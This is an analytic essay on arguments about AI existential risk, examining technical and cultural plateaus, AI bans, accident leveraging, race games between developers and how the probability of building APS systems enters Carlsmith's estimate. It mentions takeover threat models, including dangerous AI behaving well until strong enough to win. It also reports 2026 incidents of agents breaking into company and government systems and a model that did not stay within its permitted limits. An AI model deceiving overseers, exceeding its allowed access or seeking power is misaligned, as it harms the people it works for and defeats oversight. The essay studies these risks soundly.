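Cappelen and colleagues have no separate premise about incentives, which they mention only as a reason why a ban would be hard to achieve. Their argument therefore assumes that if people can build extremely powerful AI and humanity doesn't forbid it, somebody will. This leaves no clear place for a world in which investors lose interest or every laboratory separately decides to hold back. They notice part of this problem in a footnote. Science needs money, talent and suitable norms, so if AI research stalled for lack of funding, one could call that a technical plateau or a cultural one, and they leave the choice to the reader. Häggström describes another case that is hard to classify, in which developers could overcome either a technical obstacle or burdensome safety rules alone, but give up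 when they face both.

The gap is small over thousands of years, because one willing builder in all that time would be enough. It would matter more in an argument with a deadline, like Carlsmith's, since a few decades of weak demand are much easier to imagine.

### What a technical limit would have to do

One reason to expect a technical plateau, which Chalmers discussed, is that "superintelligence" may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, creativity and much else, and there may be no single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Cappelen and colleagues mention Nick Bostrom's observation that speed, at least, is easy to compare. A being that had the same thoughts as a person, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

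Their better answer is that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems about as intelligent as people, controlling much of the economy and many weapons, might be able to destroy humanity in a conflict. If so, a limit at the human level would be too high to protect humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also require that a technical plateau rule out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity.

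They give two reasons to think AI will get past any such limit. One is the possibility of an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. The other is scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how language models become more accurate as developers use more computing power.

Sceptics such as Gary Marcus reply that language models won't learn to plan just by getting bigger. His point looks weaker now that developers sell agents that plan, though they built these agents partly by training models to reason, not only by making them larger. Another worry is that developers will run out of human writing to train on, and that models learn badly from text that other models wrote. Cappelen and colleagues think both objections may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

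This is a good reply, because human-level intelligence is physically possible: human brains have it. A limit below that level would presumably have to be a limit on what people can discover or afford. It would also have to last longer than modern science has existed.

### Why a ban is hard to agree and to keep

A ban would have to last just as long, so Cappelen and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a situation that nobody has enough reason to leave. The mildest ban would allow current systems and forbid AGI, but the line between them is fuzzy. A stricter one would forbid all machine learning, and the most radical would forbid artificial computation, perhaps by outlawing programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the specialised chips that large models need. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, could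 also help deter people from developing the banned technology.

The length of time makes a big difference. Suppose a ban has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. It then has about a 96% chance of lasting from 2026 to 2070, but only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Someone could therefore reasonably give a ban a high probability in Carlsmith's argument and a very low probability in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's.

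Agreeing on a ban is difficult too. In 2024 there was no consensus that AI threatened humanity's existence, and Cappelen and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that year, "We don't have clear and present danger." AI agents have since carried out serious hacking attacks, so the lack of consensus may be a smaller obstacle now. The temptation to build AI is also strong. As people come to depend on it at work and at home, they may pass what Cappelen and colleagues call points of no return, after which further development becomes much harder to resist.

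Developers may fail to stop even if they all think AI is too dangerous, because a company that stops gives up the possible rewards but still faces the danger its rivals create. The same is true of countries, so a ban needs nearly everyone to agree at once.

### Why accidents might produce one

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways a ban could come about. People might reflect on the danger and decide against extremely powerful AI, as they came to reject chattel slavery. Leaders who benefit from the present order might bring about a ban for less noble reasons, fearing that AI would upset that order. Or future AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because those systems don't want to be improved. Peter Salib, whom they cite, has argued that AI won't want to improve itself.

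The third way, which they consider one of the most plausible, is through accidents. An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the particular capability that caused the accident, both of which are hard to achieve by argument alone.

A suitable accident may not happen, though. Small accidents are likely but probably won't frighten people enough to bring about a ban. An accident that killed half of humanity surely would, but it is much less likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a small accident, which has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and a 20% chance of a medium-sized one, which has a 20% chance of leading to a ban. The medium-sized accident then adds 4 percentage points to the probability of a ban, and the small one only 1.6. The accident must also be clearly the AI's fault, and its cause must be hard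 to fix by adjusting the system. Otherwise people will blame an operator or wait for an update. A near miss might be enough, and Cappelen and colleagues even consider that campaigners might fake an accident.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that safety research that prevents an accident can also prevent a ban that would have saved humanity. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents, since preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means being ready to use an accident to secure a ban.

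Cappelen and colleagues are cautious about how well this would work. Car crashes kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments haven't banned cars or most of what pollutes the air. They also admit that none of the accidents they cite as precedents, such as the Hindenburg disaster and several at nuclear plants, has held back a technology for close to a thousand years.

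### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. With T, C, A and O for the failure of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight:

P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T, C and A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias, and stopping at the first head. A head means humanity survives.

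Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work out the answer for several imaginary people. In the table, each story's percentage is its chance of success if the earlier stories have failed. The column for extremely powerful AI is calculated from the percentages for the two plateaus.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Extremely powerful AI exists | Humanity is destroyed |
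|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 65.6% |

The plateaus reduce the risk from 25% to 6.25% for the moderate optimist, but only from 81% to about 66% for the pessimist. Even the cultural plateau fan thinks a ban will probably fail, and would put the risk at about 68% without one.

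In the moderate optimist's case, a technical limit and a ban each have a 50% chance of working. The limit saves humanity in 50% of futures but the ban in only 25%, because humanity needs the ban only when there is no limit. Even so, taking away either one would double the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, which they say puts the risk of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, since 24% is the result for five stories rather than four. They also write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but the pessimist actually thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at about 34%, a difference of less than a factor of three.

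Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't adopt any row as their own view, but they reject the strong optimist's row and conclude that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%". They argue that even someone who gives an 80% chance that at least one plateau will work needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total risk under 5%.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone much, because it depends on the number of stories. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of ten stories a 50% chance would put the risk at about 0.1%. The multiple-stage objection therefore applies here as much as it does to Carlsmith's argument.

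A 50% chance of a technical plateau also looks too high. There is already good reason to expect APS systems before 2070, and researchers would have thousands of years after that to make something more dangerous. If the moderate optimist lowered that figure to 5% and kept the other three at 50%, the risk would be about 12%. Whether AI gets built would then depend almost entirely on the ban.

### Job losses instead of accidents

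The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four commentaries on the paper, with replies from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes the paper's case against alignment but not its account of the plateaus. The most detailed commentary on bans is *Automation and Its Discontents*, in which Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will lead to a ban. A dangerous AI might behave well until it is strong enough to win, in which case no earlier accident would prompt a ban. They also object that it may be wrong to raise the chance of serious harm to real people for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be necessary.

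Sterri and Skjelbred propose job losses, rather than accidents, as the cause of a ban. Companies can describe an accident as a glitch and fix it, but mass unemployment is harder to explain away. It would also win support from trade unions and small businesses that might otherwise ignore AI safety. Sterri and Skjelbred think the losses would have to come quickly. If they came slowly, workers would move to other jobs or blame themselves for not retraining, and governments could calm them with small concessions. So they suggest that people who want a ban might, for a while, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

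Sterri and Skjelbred describe several dangers of this plan. Skilled people who lose their jobs might use AI to do terrible things, and economic chaos could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban less likely. The plan would also need one group to speed up automation while another organised the angry workers, and it could collapse if the public found out. To the worry that a labour revolt would come too late, Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want profitable products before they pay for bigger models. If that continues, many jobs may disappear before AI can threaten humanity's survival.

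In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, and unrest usually seems only to delay automation. A small exception is New Jersey, where a law inspired partly by labour worries still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest in one country would have much effect in another. If European workers won a ban, America and China could continue automating and grow faster, which would tempt Europe to lift it. Rapid automation would also make economies depend on AI sooner, bringing the points of no return closer. They aren't sure whether this outweighs the extra public support for a ban.

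These objections are mostly convincing, but they apply to accidents too. An accident in Europe wouldn't necessarily frighten China, and accidents have no record of producing bans that last for millennia. Job losses could at least happen in many countries at about the same time.

In reply to the ethical objection, Cappelen and colleagues say they never proposed causing accidents, only making good use of those that happen. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because they wrote in the original paper that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over requiring licences in advance, and that making companies pay afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. Choosing a policy partly for that reason goes beyond making use of accidents that happen, though it isn't the same as causing them.

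### Dangers without a warning

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau may not end the danger. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which arrive as one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, such as financial crises, which build up as many systems gradually become more fragile. Before the 2008 crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing alarming happened until the whole system was fragile. Similarly, AI that never becomes extremely powerful could make governments, armies and economies so dependent on one another's systems that a single shock brings them all down.

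This also affects how a ban might come about, because if the trouble stays hidden until a tipping point, there may be no early accident to learn from. Vredenburgh therefore suggests monitoring how fragile society is becoming, much as central banks now run stress tests.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity, so that future wouldn't count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps their categories consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to achieve. A reader who was thinking only of superintelligence when estimating the probability of a plateau should lower the estimate.

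Vredenburgh also doubts that careful reflection would lead to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. But each new AI system adds only a little risk, so a government that considers one system at a time may approve every one of them, even if together they are far too dangerous. If each of 100 systems had an independent 0.1% risk of causing catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 10%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a sensible government would also consider that each year of development makes later development harder to stop. They add that the total risk must eventually cross any fixed limit. They accept that this describes an ideal government, and that actual politics may go as Vredenburgh fears.

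Leonard Dung points out that the four stories may not be the only ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might each keep the others from taking over, even if none of them is aligned or overseen. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high, so he treats the method's answer as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's leave out ways to be destroyed, so they give a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both. He argues that adding a category for "everything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

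Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, since they may have missed some ways to survive, but they doubt that it is much too high. People can probably list most of the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, because they have seen many friends miss parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so it is harder to tell whether a list of ways to survive is nearly complete.

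### When a failed ban changes the odds

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the model behind the calculation, which safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every layer. Grossi calls such models "linear" because each layer in them acts on its own, whereas in a complicated society the layers affect one another.

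He begins with oversight. The best way to watch over powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose someone with no other information gives oversight a 50% chance of working and divides this equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the methods that don't need it can work, so oversight has a 25% chance. The moderate optimist's risk then rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, an increase of half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third. He then adds a third form of oversight, banning powerful AI, which has also failed by this point. Splitting the 50% three ways leaves oversight with a chance of about 17%, and the total risk rises to 10.4%.

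This shows that 50% may be a careless estimate for oversight, but it doesn't show that the multiplication is wrong, and Grossi doesn't claim it does. The formula already uses the probability that oversight works after the other three stories have failed. His own figures also depend on how many kinds of oversight he lists. If he listed five kinds and only one was still available, the total would be about 11.3%. He acknowledges that this equal division of probabilities is controversial.

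Grossi makes a better point about bans. If an accident frightened governments into a ban and funding for AI research disappeared, powerful AI might still appear eventually, mostly by improving itself. People would then face it with outdated methods of control. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. He also imagines that the AI would learn that humanity had tried to prevent its existence, and would treat people as a threat.

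Some simple numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose extremely powerful AI is technically possible, and that without any attempt at a ban, alignment and oversight would each have a 50% chance. The risk is then 25%. An attempted ban with a 50% chance of lasting would halve this to 12.5%, if failure did no damage. But suppose a failed ban leaves alignment research so far behind that its chance of success drops to 30%. The risk becomes

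50% × 70% × 50% = 17.5%.

Trying is still better than not trying. But if the ban had only a 20% chance of lasting, the risk would be 80% × 70% × 50% = 28%, which is higher than if no one had tried. With these figures, an attempt reduces the risk only if the ban's chance of lasting is about 29% or more.

A ban could also make alignment more likely to succeed. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a ban led by workers might stigmatise or forbid alignment research, but they describe a version that freezes AI's capabilities and lets that research continue. Häggström gives the example of a technical obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070, giving researchers time to solve alignment. If a temporary ban did the same and raised the chance of solving alignment to 70%, an attempted ban with a 50% chance of lasting would reduce the risk to 7.5%.

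Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer in all these cases, as long as the figure for alignment applies to the world after a failed ban. It would be a mistake to use an estimate based on today's laboratories for a world in which a ban has collapsed after 50 years. A reader also can't choose a policy by raising only the probability of a ban, because attempting a ban may change the other figures too. Whether the attempt makes alignment more or less likely depends largely on what researchers are allowed to do while the ban lasts.

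## Whether strong incentives lead to building

People are more likely to hold back from advanced AI if they have often held back from other useful technologies. Carlsmith mentions a few examples of such restraint. Accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, though he thinks this reduction may well have done more harm than good. He writes that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further by 2021 than they did. People also avoid human cloning and some kinds of human genetic engineering, mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons.

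These examples bear directly on the building step, but Carlsmith uses them to discuss how people might correct AI systems that are already seeking power. He expects a frightening failure to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans on some kinds of automation. He doesn't ask whether the same caution might keep people from building the systems in the first place.

He also gives climate change as an example of caution failing. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, world leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse.

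### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers for AI Impacts, argues that a technology is not bound to arrive just because people can make it. People never make most of the machines they could, because most would be useless, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, and nobody has to campaign against them. She argues that if some kind of AI would almost certainly ruin whoever built it, it belongs in the same category, and people would build it only by mistake.

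She also lists technologies that seem valuable but that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any countries pursue human genetic engineering, although it might give them an advantage over their rivals and no global treaty forbids it.

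Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affects bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

This is a good reason not to treat a strong incentive as a guarantee. But many of her examples are delays. Doctors eventually got penicillin, and the ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about 30 years. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, so a delay of that length might matter a great deal to his argument if APS systems became feasible in 2045, but it would matter much less if they became feasible in 2030.

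*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives a longer list. Countries began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year AI project to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. In a later comment, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis.

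Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because the dangerous weapons that were built are better known than the ones that weren't. Also, when a government gives up a technology because of its risks, people later assume that it would never have worked.

He is probably right, but a list of abandoned technologies can also make restraint look more common than it was. For example, he says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. His list also includes projects that governments dropped because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. A case is relevant to the building step only if people could build the technology, had strong reasons to, and still didn't.

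### Nuclear power and geoengineering

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases closer to this standard. It examines when ethical concerns or worries about harm to others can outweigh a large, concrete incentive. By October 2023, the group had investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

Several countries have held back from nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the American case from the 1964 cancellation of a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, the Italian case from a 1987 referendum, and the German case from the government's 2011 decision to shut its plants. It treats all three as still continuing in 2023, and estimates that the countries were losing billions of dollars a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives.

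The reasons were mostly political. Local opposition grew into national movements, and disasters such as Chernobyl and Fukushima gave opponents memorable examples. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that Italy banned nuclear power and that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely, which kept nuclear power uncompetitive.

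Advanced AI resembles nuclear power in some ways. An accident might frighten the public, and if advanced AI needs enormous data centres, governments can find them. But an inspector can easily recognise a half-built reactor, while a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

A more serious problem is that nuclear restraint was local. France went on building plants while Italy banned them. The ban was enough for Italian voters who worried about having reactors nearby, since the danger rises roughly in proportion to the number of plants. But if a single AI system could endanger everybody, an Italian ban on AI would do little for Italians while France kept building. Because the building step is about whether *anyone* builds a technology, nuclear power counts as a technology that was built.

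Geoengineering is a better example of nearly everyone holding back. One form would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974 but treated research on it as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold. Environmental groups still stopped experiments, and as of 2023 nobody had used the technique to cool the planet. Opponents of experiments argue partly that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but it is hard to show that without experiments.

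So climate scientists and fairly small groups of activists held back something that might be worth trillions. But they did it while the field was tiny and one editor's opinion could make a big difference. AI research is already a huge profession, and many people have built careers in it.

It is also unclear who was really tempted to cool the planet. An AI company can charge its customers, but no company could charge for a cooler planet, because everyone would benefit from it. Nor has warming yet done enough damage to make governments desperate. AI Impacts considers this sort of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The benefit a single actor could have kept for itself might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

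The medical trials show how an institution can make restraint last. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But the review boards that approve trials get the blame if one goes badly and little credit if it goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. A regulator with the same power over AI might be just as cautious, but a country would first have to create one, and its rivals would have to do the same.

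In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists some conditions that seem to have helped people hold back from building technologies in the past: a long period of development with no profitable products, a single institution in control of the technology, and public dislike of it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. This seems right, though public dislike could grow quickly. AI companies sell each new model while they work on the next, so they don't have to fund decades of research without revenue.

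### Building despite a known danger

All this assumes that people see the danger clearly enough to be tempted to stop. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), also by Grace, argues that even people who see the danger may not stop, because someone can badly want humanity to survive and still have a selfish reason to use a dangerous system.

One example is a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. This person thinks that relying on AI lawyers is slowly taking power away from humanity, and objects to this. But hiring one AI lawyer makes almost no difference, so avoiding it doesn't seem worth an extra $9,900.

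Another example is a person deciding whether to release the largest AI model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it will destroy humanity. If this person values humanity's future ten times as much as a successful career, releasing the model has an expected loss equal to a tenth of a career, while cancelling it might lose them most of one. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, cancelling achieves even less.

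Both examples are about using or releasing AI, but the same reasoning applies to building it, and it also answers part of Grace's argument about useless machines. A machine that is certain to kill its maker is useless, but a selfish person would find it a good investment to own one that makes them rich now and might kill everybody in 20 years.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace uses simple games to model two rivals deciding whether to build. Each has ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes the other's ten units, so each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. In what she calls a suicide race, building destroys everything both sides have, so neither has any reason to build. She then considers a mixture of the two, in which there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either or both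 sides build. The table gives one player's expected result.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player holds back | −10 | 0 |

In this game, each player does best by doing what the other does. Purely selfish players can therefore both hold back if each expects the other to, but they will race if both expect a race.

If the chance of destruction is p, building alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, which is positive when p is below 45%. If the rival is building, joining in is better as long as p is below 90%. So with Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45%, build only if the rival does when it is between 45% and 90%, and never build when it is above 90%.

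Prominent people in AI give risk figures well below 45%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something less than extinction. If they believed these numbers and were playing Grace's game, they would build even if nobody else did.

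But Grace made the payoffs up, and she notes that human extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%. The threshold for joining a rival stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the risk the rival has already created. A player who puts the risk at 20% would therefore join a race but not start one. This may be roughly the position of an AI developer who says the whole industry should slow down but keeps building in the meantime.

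Real developers also have more than two options. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, and some of the safety work helps the rival too. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The other side should still work entirely on safety, even though it will certainly lose the race. The rival gets half the benefit of that work, and this is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace warns that the model isn't very good, but it shows that a rival's decision to race isn't automatically a reason to race.

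### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

AI developers have recently made some decisions to hold back. A developer can delay building a system, build it but not release it, or decide never to build it. Anyone citing such decisions as evidence of restraint should distinguish among them, because the premise that the system will be built is false only if everyone who could build it decides never to, and keeps to that decision until the deadline.

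OpenAI has delayed training several times. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), in the summer it paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, until 28 August. In September, it paused the training of its latest models again after further security incidents. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

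OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a clear case of a company giving up money because of a safety problem. But the model exists, so the decision is evidence about deployment, not building. It is imperfect evidence even about deployment, because a company can give a model real influence by using it for its own work without selling it.

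In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing AI if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Even so, Anthropic announced at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. That pause was much narrower than the one it had once promised.

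The February policy fits the version of Grace's game in which destruction means a loss of 100 units. A company that is well ahead may be willing to stop, because it can do so without letting another company win the race. A company with a rival close behind has less reason to stop, since the rival will create much of the danger anyway.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general idea and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Evaluators can make a dangerous project harder to hide but don't necessarily slow it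 down. The other two proposals could, but no company can carry them out alone.

The American government has so far refused to help with this. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). He signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

These decisions are still encouraging in one way, because they suggest that a leading company will sometimes stop profitable work for the sake of safety, which was easy to deny before 2026. They should make a reader somewhat more confident that companies will respond when they see a system misbehave.

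These pauses are much weaker evidence that nobody will build APS systems. Those of known length lasted weeks, and even if every developer paused for a month each year from now on, they would lose less than four years of work by 2070. The companies were also trying to make their systems safe enough to continue with, and they didn't announce that they had given up on more powerful ones. If APS systems don't exist yet, a pause in training mostly affects when they become feasible, so it belongs under the feasibility premise.

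### Why the number of builders matters

One company's restraint also says little about what other companies will do. Suppose that someone able to build an APS system has a 2% chance of doing so each year. The chance that this one actor holds back for 20 years is 98% multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%, so the chance that it builds is 33%. If ten actors each have the same 2% chance and decide independently, all of them must hold back in every one of the 20 years:

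P(at least one builds) = 1 − 0.98^(10 × 20) ≈ 98%.

Each of the ten would more likely than not go 20 years without building, but at least one of them would almost certainly build in that time. For there to be an even chance of none of them building, each member's yearly chance of building would have to be about 0.35%.

A long deadline has a similar effect. If APS systems became feasible in 2030 and only one actor could build them, a 2% chance each year that it did so would still give a 55% chance of building by 2070.

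Carlsmith thinks that once somebody can create APS systems, more and more people around the world will probably become able to, unless someone makes an effort to prevent it. If safety work slows developers down, the least careful ones may move ahead. Even if careful developers hold back, others could then still build the systems.

Human gene editing illustrates how a taboo can keep a practice rare without preventing it entirely. Countries with very different cultures nearly all avoid it, but Grace mentions that one scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison. Secrecy can also weaken a taboo. AI Impacts gives the example of the Soviet Union, which continued biological weapons research in secret.

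The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that the actors decide independently, though, and a treaty would break that assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a treaty that stops all ten actors for the whole 20 years, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance that somebody builds falls to about 49%. If the treaty binds only nine of them, the tenth still has a 33% chance of building under the treaty, and the overall chance is about 66%. The treaty then lowers the chance that somebody builds by about a third less than if it had bound all ten.

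A shared supplier could do the same thing without a treaty. If all ten actors need advanced chips from one manufacturer, and there is a 40% chance that it refuses to supply them for the whole period, the chance that at least one of them builds is about 59%. A refusal would stop them only while they have no other source of chips and don't already own enough. It could also be treated as a reason why APS systems aren't feasible, so a reader has to count it under either feasibility or incentives, but not both.

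People can also act alike without any agreement or common supplier. Grace's example is that almost nobody eats sand, because people can all see that it is a bad idea. If the danger of some kind of AI became that obvious, most developers might stop at about the same time. But ten developers who read the same overconfident research could also all decide at once that their systems are safe.

Assuming independence is therefore too pessimistic for a world with good evidence and strong institutions. Still, the calculation shows why examples of individual restraint should reassure us only a little. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but others built them.

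On this evidence, about 90% seems a reasonable probability that somebody builds APS systems by 2070, if they are feasible, there are strong incentives to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build. Most of the technologies that nearly everyone left alone offered little profit to any single builder, whereas AI offers a great deal. The remaining 10% covers the chance that a lasting treaty, control over chips, or a danger so obvious that nobody wants to take the risk prevents them from being built. Someone who gives a figure near 50% has to think there is about an even chance that one of these will do so.

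### Adding the building step to Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's fourth premise, about harm from deployed systems, already allows for the chance that nobody builds one. Multiplying his 5.1% by a separate probability of building would therefore count that chance twice. It would lower the estimate to 4.6% if building has a 90% chance and to 2.6% if it has a 50% chance.

His 65% for that premise must be the product of at least three probabilities, each of which takes his first three premises as given:

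P(fourth premise) = P(built) × P(deployed | built) × P(serious damage | deployed)

For example, the figures could be 90%, 95% and 76%, which multiply to 65%. Listing them separately makes the argument clearer but leaves the total at 5.1%. A reader who includes a separate 90% chance of building but leaves the fourth premise at 65% counts the same restraint twice.

Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith about building should replace his figure instead of adding another. If the other probabilities stay the same, then

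new total = 5.1% × (reader's chance of building ÷ Carlsmith's chance of building).

Since Carlsmith gives no figure of his own, the table compares the careless method with the correct one for two possibilities.

| Reader's chance of building | Careless: multiply 5.1% by it | Correct, if Carlsmith assumed 90% | Correct, if Carlsmith assumed 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
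| 50% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The careless method always gives too low an answer, and it can even move the total in the wrong direction. If Carlsmith assumed that building was 70% likely and a reader thinks it is 90% likely, the total should rise to 6.6%, but the careless method lowers it to 4.6%.

Anyone who thinks building is only 50% likely must also lower the 65% for the fourth premise to 50% or less.

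The same method works for deployment. Suppose a reader accepts the example figures but lowers the chance of deployment from 95% to 80% because GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. The probability of the fourth premise falls from 65% to about 55%, and the total falls from 5.1% to about 4.3%, while the chance that somebody builds an APS system stays at 90%.
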